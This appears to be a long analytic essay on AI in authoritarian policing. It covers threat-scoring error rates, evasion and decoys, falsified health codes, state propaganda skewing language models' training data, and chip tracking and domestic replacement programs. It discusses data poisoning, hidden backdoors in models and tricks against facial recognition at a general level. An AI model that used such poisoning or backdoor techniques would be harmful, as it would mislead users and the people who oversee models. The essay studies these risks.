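Software that rates people by risk needs a cutoff, just as a face matcher does. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice of cutoff "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low cutoff can lead to innocent people being harassed and turning against the government, while a high one lets more conspirators escape notice.

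In one example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If this means that it correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else, it flags nearly all ten threats, along with about 10,000 other people. Only about one alert in 1,000 concerns a real threat. An alert still has some value, because a flagged person is about a hundred times as likely to be a threat as someone chosen at random, but police who treat it as proof will almost always be wrong.

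Deception makes this worse. Suppose evasion halves the number of real threats flagged, and decoys (harmless people or accounts that look threatening) double the false alarms. The police then have five real threats among about 20,000 alerts, or one in 4,000. Each alert is a quarter as likely to indicate a real threat as before, even though nobody has tampered with the software.

| Situation | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Alerts per real threat |
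|---|---|---|---|
| Anastasopoulos and Lian's example | 10 | 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| The same system with evasion and decoys | 5 | 20,000 | About 4,000 |
| A stricter cutoff, without deception | 5 | 100 | 21 |
| A second, independent check of every alert in the first example | 10 | 100 | 11 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach" and that more computing power can't change the arithmetic. The last two rows, whose numbers are also invented, suggest that they are right about perfection but too pessimistic about how useful an imperfect system could be. If the police accept missing half the threats, they might get a list of about 100 names, few enough for a small team to investigate. A second check could shorten the list without losing many threats, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two programs that rely on the same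 arrest files will tend to flag the same innocent people, and a good decoy may deceive both.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also expect governments to swing between tightening and loosening their controls, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's "zero covid" policy. After almost three years of lockdowns, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation since the pandemic began. This is weak evidence about threat assessment, because the lockdowns were also damaging the economy and the health codes rated people's risk of infection, not their loyalty. But the episode shows that wrongly restricting huge numbers of people can become a political problem even for a strong dictatorship.

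### Citizens who evade

The November protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no forbidden words to filter. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe other simple methods, such as moving from public posts to private chats or leaving phones at home. These methods mostly deprive the system of data. They are safest when many people use them for ordinary reasons, because leaving a phone at home only on protest days could itself suggest that its owner is protesting.

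Evasion also makes threat assessment models outdated. A model is trained on past behavior, and people change their behavior once they realize what the police are looking for. The police can retrain the model on newer data, but they first have to find some of the people it missed.

Tricks against facial recognition get more attention than the evidence justifies. Hong Kong protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some activists in Russia painted their faces with "dazzle" makeup. Guan Xiaohong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told China Youth Daily (2026) that specially made glasses could make a system mistake one person for another. None of these accounts includes a field test, so it is unclear how often such tricks work on the street.

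Tricks for defeating facial recognition will probably work less well on city streets than in a laboratory. A person crossing a city passes many cameras, at different angles and in different light, and the police may need only one good picture. If a trick had a 90 percent chance of defeating each camera, and each result were independent, someone who passed ten cameras would escape all of them only about 35 percent of the time. An umbrella blocks the view more reliably than makeup does, but either an open umbrella or a painted face would attract attention in a metro station. The police may also be able to identify the person from a phone or fare card instead.

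People sometimes defeat a system without hiding from it. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women in Iran kept appearing unveiled in public despite the cameras installed to catch them. Those cameras also did not keep people off the streets in January 2026. The software may have identified many of the unveiled women correctly, but its alerts are of limited use when there are more offenders than the police can punish.

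### Officials who falsify

The red health codes in Henan show how easily people with authorized access can put false information into a working system. Sixth Tone reported that several rural banks stopped cash withdrawals in April 2022 after a shareholder fled, and that hundreds of people came to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their savings. Many then found that their codes had turned red.

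City investigators traced this to five people, whom Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022) identifies as four officials and a big-data company executive. Two of the officials authorized the change, and the other two carried it out with the executive, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*. Of the two who carried it out, one worked on "stability maintenance", the Chinese government's term for preventing unrest, and the other managed health codes. The group gave red codes to 1,317 depositors, of whom only 446 were in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that someone had sent them.

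The checkpoints that stopped the depositors were working properly, but they could not distinguish red codes assigned because of a bank account from those assigned because of an infection. Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) notes that the authorities announced the punishments after depositors had complained publicly. Sixth Tone found that red codes were still appearing the following month.

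In Henan, officials deceived the system to control citizens. Officials can also deceive their own leaders, which is the main concern of Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) in *Spirals of Delusion*. They argue that every government needs feedback about whether its policies work. Democracies get much of it from elections, opposition parties and the press. Dictatorships suppress those sources and rely more on figures from officials whose careers may depend on those figures.

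After the SARS epidemic of 2003, for example, China built an online system for reporting disease. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities did not use it. They punished a doctor who had reported the illness, and they kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over. Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty had similar problems, although he credited its success partly to big data and AI. Some officials met their targets by moving poor villagers into city apartments, where the villagers fell back into poverty.

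Farrell and his co-authors expect machine learning to reinforce such errors. Suppose two districts have equally many dissidents, but the police distrust the first and patrol it more, so they make 60 arrests there and 40 in the second. Software trained on these arrests sends 60 percent of patrols to the first district, where the police again make 60 percent of the arrests. The prediction looks accurate every year, and the police can't tell from the data that the districts have equally many dissidents. If the software gives the district with more arrests an even larger share of patrols, the gap in arrests will grow. People in a democracy have some chance of challenging a biased system publicly, but in a dictatorship they risk arrest if they complain.

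This argument applies less well to direct measurements. A camera can count a crowd without relying on the mayor's estimate. *Spirals of Delusion* relies mostly on statistics and bureaucratic behavior from before police used much AI. Even in the poverty campaign, officials produced the right numbers by moving people and did not have to fool a model. The essay gives good reasons to expect self-deception where software learns from officials' past judgments, but it gives no case in which such software misled a dictator.

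### Propaganda that returns as training data

A state can also deceive itself through large language models. Some give more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, and Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced a likely reason in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for long passages that matched the wording of about 730,000 articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected.

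About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64 percent) matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread across the web, so a developer who left out official sites would still keep most of the propaganda.

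To test how such text affects a model, the researchers further trained Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China more favorably to the government than the original model did almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy.

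The team could not retrain commercial models, so it compared their answers in two languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which answer came from a question asked in Chinese. They judged that answer more favorable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, but showed no such preference when the questions weren't about China. The researchers then tested models on 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favorably in the local language than in English.

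None of the six studies alone proves that propaganda caused the bias in commercial models, because the developers keep their training data secret. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations, but think propaganda best explains all six together. They also believe the influence has so far been unintentional.

None of the studies tested software that ranks suspects or measures discontent, so the consequences for police can only be inferred. Suppose a security agency uses a language model to summarize complaints about a provincial government. If the model was trained mostly on official accounts, it may treat those accounts as accurate and dismiss accurate complaints as exaggerated. Its summaries would then repeat the state's propaganda to senior officials while appearing to be independent analysis.

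Censorship could add to the problem. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A security agency could commission a model without those restrictions, but its training text would still contain propaganda.

### Foreign services that plant signals

China's Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence and secret police agency, has repeatedly warned about data poisoning. In August 2025 it cited research in which false text amounting to 0.01 percent of the data increased harmful outputs by 11.2 percent (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). It also warned of "recursive pollution", in which one model's false output becomes training data for the next.

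A second warning, on 21 April 2026, focused more on enemies abroad. According to 聯合新聞網's *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*, the ministry thought data poisoning might involve espionage and could distort the statistics the government uses to make decisions. It singled out "generative engine optimization", which means writing web pages so that chatbots will find and repeat their claims. Companies use this to advertise products, but the ministry feared that hostile foreign groups could use it to spread political rumors. It also warned of hidden backdoors in models.

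MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator also included data poisoning in a four-month campaign against abuses of AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six AI risks in the regulator's journal, with threats to political security first. He also named two American models as signs of growing hacking capabilities but did not claim that anyone had used them against China, according to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026).

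These statements show that a powerful security service worries about false data, but they are poor evidence that foreign services are supplying it. The ministry's April warning named no case, and the ministry has an interest in making foreign threats look serious. Shen Yang, a Tsinghua University professor quoted by Zou, thinks people who manipulate AI data usually act alone rather than in a coordinated plot.

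A foreign intelligence service might find decoys attractive because they would not require access to police computers. It could use false accounts or staged meetings to make a harmless group look like a conspiracy, but it would probably need a source inside the police to know whether this had worked. A successful decoy harms the people the police arrest because of it, so a dissident movement that used decoys to overload a system would endanger its own neighbors.

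The Chinese government's remedy could also make the system less accurate. An annotator of training data told China Youth Daily that foreign models had given ambiguous answers on ethnic issues. His team therefore looks for official sources and scores other texts on five qualities, including factual accuracy and "values". Such screening may remove planted rumors, but it will probably also remove true reports that embarrass the government. If it does, the model will learn even more from the kind of text that Waight and colleagues found so effective at changing a model's answers.

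### How much error a regime can tolerate

A dictator may not mind 10,000 false alarms. If one alert in 1,000 is real, acting on all of them makes sense to him as long as missing a threat would harm him more than about 1,000 times as much as harassing an innocent person. He may well think a coup would do that much harm. Evasion and decoys raise the required ratio to about 4,000, which he might still accept. He can also keep most responses small, such as a phone call or a visit from a local officer, and save prison for the few people who worry him most.

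The mass internment in Xinjiang is the clearest example of this tolerance, because a government prepared to do that is not trying to find ten real threats in a million. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that arbitrary punishment creates grievances and teaches people that obedience won't protect them. But fear can keep people quiet for a long time, and Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that many citizens censor themselves because the state might be watching.

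Police often don't need predictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying known people in controlled settings, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human reviewers. Moscow's metro system doesn't have to predict who will protest if the police have put known activists on a watchlist. In China, facial recognition appears to have reduced local unrest even though nobody has shown that it can predict who will rebel.

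The calibration dilemma is therefore most serious when a government searches a whole population for enemies it doesn't yet know. It helps established activists little, but a new conspirator with a clean record, such as an army officer planning a coup, has a much better chance of staying hidden among the false alarms.

### RYaN and the fear of nuclear attack

The consequences can be far worse when the threat being assessed is another country. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear first strike. The National Security Archive (2018) notes that there was no evidence of such a plan. The search for these preparations was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, and East German foreign intelligence worked on it with the KGB until 1989, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

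A computer program called VRYAN supported the operation. According to a secret 1990 report by PFIAB, a board that advised the US president on intelligence, a special KGB unit ran the program. It was meant to measure the balance of power objectively and warn if the Soviet Union fell so far behind that a preemptive attack might be considered. The report, quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, describes a database of more than 40,000 weighted elements and calls the Soviets "highly dependent" on the model during the war scare.

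In a weighted model, someone has to choose the indicators and decide how much each one counts. The CIA's (1997) historical study of the war scare found that the KGB already believed in the early 1980s that the balance was turning against the Soviet Union. People with that belief were likely to choose indicators that reflected it. Field officers had a similar bias, because reporting a false sign of war was much less risky for them than missing a real one. Andropov had in effect ordered them to set a very low threshold for reporting, and their reports could then seem to confirm what he had already feared.

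The Soviet war scare did not require outside deception. The CIA study suggests that Moscow was also reacting to real Western naval activity, so the KGB did not entirely invent the fear. The study considers genuine fear a better explanation than Soviet propaganda, which is how some observers at the time dismissed the war scare. The computer's contribution is less clear, since Soviet leaders might have been just as frightened without it. People also presumably chose VRYAN's weights, while a modern model would learn many of its own from data.

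The same pattern can appear without computers. *Spirals of Delusion* attributes Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine partly to a false picture of Ukrainian morale and of his own army. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a theoretical model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, because better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop the ruler. A threat-assessment system could help such a ruler if it gave him information his subordinates were afraid to report. If it learned from their reports, it would pass on the same errors faster and make them look more precise.

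This makes planted signals dangerous for the country that plants them. A foreign service might invent a conspiracy to waste the secret police's time, but it can't control who else sees the evidence. If the regime's military analysts mistook the conspiracy for the first stage of an invasion, they might advise the ruler to strike first.

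## Dependence on foreign chips and software, and programs to replace them

A government that fears backdoors in foreign products, or spying by the companies that sell them, can try to stop buying abroad. China, Russia and Iran have all begun programs of indigenization, the replacement of foreign hardware and software with domestic products. Whether these programs make a regime safer depends partly on what harm a foreign supplier could have done to it.

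A country whose companies make essential chips may be able to refuse sales, locate the chips it has sold, and switch them off. The United States already refuses sales and can locate some chips, and by December 2026 Congress was close to requiring much wider tracking. The Chinese government alleges that the United States can also shut chips down remotely, and an American congressman has proposed a limited form of remote shutdown. Nobody has publicly shown that any AI chip on sale can be shut down this way.

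### American technology in Chinese policing

In September 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation of what American companies had sold to Chinese police. According to *Takeaways from AP's investigation*, IBM's agents in China sold its i2 software, which maps connections between people, to the Xinjiang police, the Ministry of State Security and many other police units during the 2010s. One of the agents, the Chinese company Landasoft, then copied i2 and built its own policing software from it. In an account of its methods carried by the Tribune, the agency said its reporters used leaked Landasoft emails and a company database, which they checked with the freelance journalist who had obtained them, as well as purchasing records and other public documents.

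IBM called any past dealings with Chinese government agencies "old, stale interactions" and said it had no control over any present abuse of old systems. That answer suits IBM, but a supplier's power is in fact limited. Once Landasoft had its own version of the software, the United States could no longer keep it from the Xinjiang police by refusing to sell it.

Export controls did little visible harm to China's camera makers. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted American sales to Hikvision, Dahua and several facial recognition companies because of their role in Xinjiang. Hikvision still reported that its annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 89 billion in 2023. It might have grown faster without the controls, and its profit fell by almost a quarter in 2022, but Chinese police could still buy its cameras. Cameras need much less powerful chips than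 data centers that train language models, so camera makers have more suppliers to choose from.

### Refusing to sell

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but many still get through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total AI computing power. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but even the low figure would supply many police departments. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found chips arriving through university purchases and through Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

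A supplier's refusal to sell also doesn't disable the chips a government already has. Moscow's cameras kept matching faces after Nvidia and Intel stopped shipping to Russia in 2022. The effects build slowly, as parts fail and newer models need more computing power than the old chips can provide, so the government has time to find a smuggler or another supplier.

The buyer's government can also block chip sales. In January 2026 the United States began considering applications to sell China the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including testing by a third party in the United States and a cap on exports at half the number sold to American customers. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports, and around 600,000 H200s ended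 up in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter ending on 25 October, then said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The number of chips waiting in Hong Kong is about equal to Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled through 2025. Beijing was apparently willing to leave them idle while Chinese companies were short of computing power, which suggests that it takes independence seriously. It is unclear from this whether Beijing feared American access or wanted to give Chinese chipmakers a captive market.

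### The H20 dispute

Nvidia had designed an earlier chip, the H20, to be weak enough for export to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry location tracking, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

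Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then published a post arguing that they should never have any, because hackers would find them. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in access for government agencies. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that a researcher showed within a year how to defeat it. The chip protected the government's access with a 16-bit check value. This had only 65,536 possibilities, so a user could try values until one passed and then encrypt messages that the government could not open.

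The Chinese regulator published no evidence for its claims. Its claim about tracking was close to the truth, since Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who had designed chips, had told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's products. No public evidence supports its claim about remote shutdown. Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to deny that its chips could be shut down remotely, but it also had a strong reason not to build that capability, because it could lose most of its foreign customers if a single engineer anywhere found it.

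The regulator's motives are hard to separate. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security warned of foreign chips with deliberate backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips and operating systems. Doubts about the H20 also helped Huawei, which sells a competing product. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not a penalty in Chinese law but can lead to a formal security review. The American memory chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, less than two months after the review began, and operators of critical infrastructure had to drop its products.

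### How location verification works

GPS would be a poor way to locate a chip because the signal is weak inside data centers and easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

Suppose a company has registered a chip in southern Malaysia, and a trusted "landmark" server is in Singapore. The server sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with a secret key that the manufacturer built in and then sends back. The signature proves that this particular chip replied, and the new number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so if the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometers from the server. If smugglers had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, the reply would take at least about 26 milliseconds.

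Smugglers can delay a chip's answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but they can't make the signal travel faster. To fake a nearby location, they would have to extract the secret key and use it on a machine in Malaysia. The measurement is rough because cables take detours and networks have queues. Supporters of the method put its accuracy at about 50 miles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

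The method looks cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that updating the chips' built-in software would cost less than a million dollars and that running 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, less than the price of many single shipments of smuggled chips.

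### Why it is not a kill switch

The result is an estimate of distance on someone else's server, and the chip keeps computing wherever it is. A kill switch needs a further mechanism that stops the chip when it receives a command or fails to receive permission.

Foster has proposed a licensing system. In 2025 he planned a bill to keep chips from starting up without a proper export license, and in November 2026 he announced a stricter proposal for the following year under which advanced chips would have to verify a license, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). If a police data center cuts its outside connections, a tracking system shows only that some chips have stopped responding, and the police can keep using them. Under a licensing system, those chips could stop working when their license expired. Licensing could therefore affect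 an authoritarian government that keeps its most sensitive computers offline, while tracking would have little effect on it.

Chinese officials still have some reason to be suspicious, since both systems rely on a secret key in the chip and on trusted software from the manufacturer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that regulators might one day lock or slow chips in forbidden places, if manufacturers add separate mechanisms to do so. A buyer who installs an official update for tracking may worry about what the next one will do. But the buyer can decline updates or test them on a few machines first, and an offline chip won't receive them.

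Nvidia already offers a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool as open source and says it can only read data from the chips and send it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips but gave no starting date for the requirement. An intelligence service could want this data for reasons unrelated to smuggling. A chip's power use shows when it is busy, so records from thousands of chips might indicate when a customer was training a large model.

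### The Chip Security Act

Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives in May 2025, alongside a Senate version by Tom Cotton. The act would require companies to verify where exported AI chips are and report suspected diversions to the government. Companies could verify locations with signals from the chips, inspections or written declarations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

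The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that of course they could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a reporter's request for confirmation, but its November announcement makes the industry's objection hard to defend.

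A better objection is that tracking may drive customers away. Foreign governments that dislike tracked chips could buy from Huawei instead, and the United States would lose the sale and whatever it could have learned from it. Supporters reply that tracking would let the United States allow more sales to friendly countries, because it would no longer have to ban sales to a whole region to stop smuggling from it. Both effects are plausible, and their size depends on how good the alternatives to Nvidia become.

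Supporters also overstate one of the bill's assurances. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring them. A company could still build one voluntarily, and a later Congress could require it, so the clause would do little to reassure a suspicious buyer in Beijing.

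Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by 3 December 2026 to add the act to the annual defense bill with minimal changes. Support had grown in November during a scandal over Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore that American prosecutors are investigating for alleged smuggling. The defense bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Two companion measures would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

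### Programs to replace foreign technology

China, Russia and Iran began their replacement programs well before the H20 dispute. Much of the public information about China's program comes from the press, because the central order is secret. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2024 that this order, a 2022 directive called Document 79, requires state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. Officials let executives read it but not copy it. The Financial Times reported the same month that separate guidelines were steering government offices away from Intel and AMD processors and Microsoft's Windows.

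| Program | What it replaces | Date or deadline | Known progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Document 79 (2022) | Foreign software in state-owned companies | 2027 | Companies report every quarter, but not to the public |
| China, purchasing guidelines (2023) | Foreign processors, operating systems and databases in government offices | No public end date | A first list of 18 approved processors, all from Chinese companies |
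| Russia, decree 166 (2022) | Foreign software in the most important critical systems of state bodies and state companies | 1 January 2025 | Deadline passed; no full public audit |
| Russia, decree 250 (2022) | Security products from "unfriendly" countries in critical systems | 1 January 2025 | Deadline passed; no full public audit |
| Russia, resolution 1912 (2023) | Hardware in critical systems that is not on an approved list | 1 January 2030 | In transition |
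| Iran, National Information Network | Dependence on foreign connections and online services | First phase opened in August 2016 | Many domestic services can run while the country is cut off |

In January 2026 China extended the effort to security software. Reuters reported that the authorities had told companies to stop using products from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks and Check Point. Replacement makes most sense for security software because its access to a computer would be extremely useful to an intelligence service. To catch intruders, it needs permission to inspect almost every file and process, and it often sends suspicious material to its maker's servers.

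China's steps against foreign AI models have been milder. OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially serve users in mainland China, so developers there reach American models through relay services, which forward their questions and return the answers. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned that some relays keep users' data without proper encryption, secretly substitute cheaper models or contain backdoors, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors*. The ministry advised developers to use authorized platforms, but price and quality gave them reasons to keep using relays. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found relays selling access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. American models also held the top six places in a ranking of coding ability at the time.

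Russia's camera market shows a loophole in its rules, because some Chinese cameras are sold there under Russian brands. A replacement program that counts labels will record these cameras as domestic, although a Chinese company may still write their software. Measured progress therefore means little unless someone inspects the hardware and software inside the devices.

Iran's network, by contrast, is meant to keep banks, government offices and approved apps running inside the country, so that the authorities can cut off the rest of the internet with less disruption. They did this in November 2019, when the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connections to the outside at about 5 percent of normal for several days. The network has helped the authorities against protesters, but it did not keep Israel out of Tehran's cameras. Iran had moved its connections inside the country but still relied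 on old foreign equipment.

### Does replacement buy safety?

The best historical evidence that avoiding foreign technology can protect a state comes from the Soviet Union and China, which never bought Crypto AG's rigged cipher machines and so avoided having their messages read through them. Similarly, if a state writes its own software, an American court can't reach it through an order to an American company, and no foreign government can end its subscription or withhold its updates.

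But Soviet codes also failed through domestic carelessness. In the 1940s American codebreakers began to read some Soviet intelligence messages because a Soviet factory had printed duplicate pages of keys that clerks were supposed to use only once. No purchasing rule would have prevented this. Chinese police and their contractors have had similar failures. The Shanghai police left their database open without a password, and a Chinese company built the internet filter whose files leaked in 2025. A disgruntled technician can copy a Chinese-made database as easily as an American one, and a foreign service that loses its access through a supplier will presumably try harder to recruit such technicians.

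Replacing several foreign security products with a single domestic one can also concentrate risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that five products each protect a fifth of a country's police stations, and that each has a 10 percent chance of a disastrous flaw in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is about 41 percent, but the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. If the government approves only one domestic product, the chance of a failure drops to 10 percent, but a failure exposes every station. The average loss is the same in both cases. A ruler who can survive small leaks but not a total collapse should therefore prefer five products, provided they do not share underlying code.

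A domestic product may also have been tested less. Researchers all over the world look for flaws in Windows and publish what they find, while fewer outsiders examine a program that only Chinese state companies use. Such a program is harder for amateurs to attack because they can't easily obtain a copy, but it may be easier for a large intelligence service that does obtain one, since nobody else is likely to find and report the flaws the service is using.

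How much performance a state loses by switching to domestic chips depends on the task. Transformer's article, written soon after the H20 dispute, described a rumored Nvidia chip for China that would have half the power of the company's best and still beat anything available in the country. That gap is a serious handicap for a company that trains large language models, but it matters much less to a police department that compares faces, which can buy twice as many slower chips and pay a larger electricity bill. Enforcement systems may be among the easier systems to move to domestic hardware, at least until the police want models that can search every camera for anything matching a written description.

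China still depends partly on foreign chipmaking tools. CSET finds that Chinese companies are steadily gaining market share in these tools but remain weak in lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and one of the pending American bills would require foreign toolmakers to get US permission to service restricted machines there. A foreign government that controls the servicing of lithography machines can slow chip production, but it can't use the machines to read police files. Replacing finished foreign products therefore still leaves China better off, because the remaining suppliers can only withhold equipment and servicing, and a government can prepare for that by stockpiling.

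Replacing foreign chips and software therefore protects against the foreign supplier but almost nobody else. That may be worth the price for China, because the United States has both the motive and the legal means to act through its companies. But where an enforcement system's most common failures have been open databases and disloyal staff, the police might have made it safer by spending the same money on passwords, access logs and prompt repairs.

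### States that can only change patrons

Few other governments can attempt to replace foreign chips and software as China is doing. A country without a chip industry or large software companies can choose its foreign suppliers, but it will still depend on them. When Pakistan's Canadian supplier left, a Chinese company took over. Iran depends heavily on Chinese electronics because sanctions keep most other suppliers away.

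Such a government can choose the patron with the least interest in removing it. This is often sensible, but a patron's interests can change, as seems to have happened to Myanmar's junta in 2023. The government can also divide its purchases, with cameras from one country and filters from another, so that no single patron can see the whole system. This will expose parts of the system to more foreign intelligence services, and the government will need engineers who can make the products work together. Open-weight models and open-source software partly reduce the dependence, because a state can download them once and run them offline. However, a model could still contain a hidden backdoor, and the state would need foreign chips to run it.

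Smaller states can also lose access to chips because of disputes between other countries. On 17 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced limits on shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because Chinese companies had been renting computing power there, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

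### What would show that indigenization works

To find out whether replacing foreign computers has made its systems safer, a government would have to compare break-ins before and after the change, sorted by how the intruder got in. The number of computers replaced only measures effort. If replacement works, intrusions through suppliers' updates and remote accounts should become rare, without an equal rise in intrusions through stolen passwords, bribed staff and flaws in the new products. The government could also compare agencies that switched early with similar agencies that switched late. It would have to search equally hard for intrusions in both groups, because an agency that has just installed new monitoring will discover more old intrusions.

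Outsiders will see little of this, but they can test some domestic products themselves. A research team that obtained Chinese or Russian security software could count its serious flaws, compare them with those in a foreign equivalent, report them, and measure how long the repairs take. The team could also open devices labeled as domestic and trace where the chips and software came from.

The most convincing evidence of whether China's replacement program works would come from the internal records of a foreign intelligence service. The program would have succeeded if those records showed that the service lost a source when a ministry replaced its American software, and then failed for years to find another way in. If the service instead regained access within a few months through a careless contractor, China would have spent a great deal of money only to make it change its methods.

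## One integrated police platform or many separate ones

An intruder who breaks into a police computer can take only the data it can reach. A government can limit this through compartmentalization, which means keeping databases and agencies separate so that one breach does not expose the rest. But separation also limits the police. If different institutions hold people's faces, phone locations and bank accounts, an officer who wants to know everything about one person has to request records from each one and wait. Software that can read all the records can connect a face, a phone and an account in seconds, and can find suspects no officer had thought to ask about. An intruder who gets into that software, or a clerk who takes bribes, can do the same.

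### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials in Xinjiang use to access the region's unified police system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The Berlin security company Cure53 reverse engineered the app. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes the November 2017 version of the app. The researchers had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so they learned what information the app requested and displayed but little about how the central system worked.

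The platform files its data under each person's national ID number. Officials enter details such as height, blood type, relatives, car and bank account. Other data come from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity records and parcel deliveries. Some checkpoints also secretly collect identifying codes from people's phones.

Joining these records reveals things no single database would show. A petrol station records who buys fuel, and the vehicle register records who owns the car. If the names don't match, the platform sends an officer to find out why. It also flags people who use a phone registered to someone else, consume an unusual amount of electricity, stay abroad "for too long" or leave their home area without permission. A relative's new phone number can also prompt an investigation.

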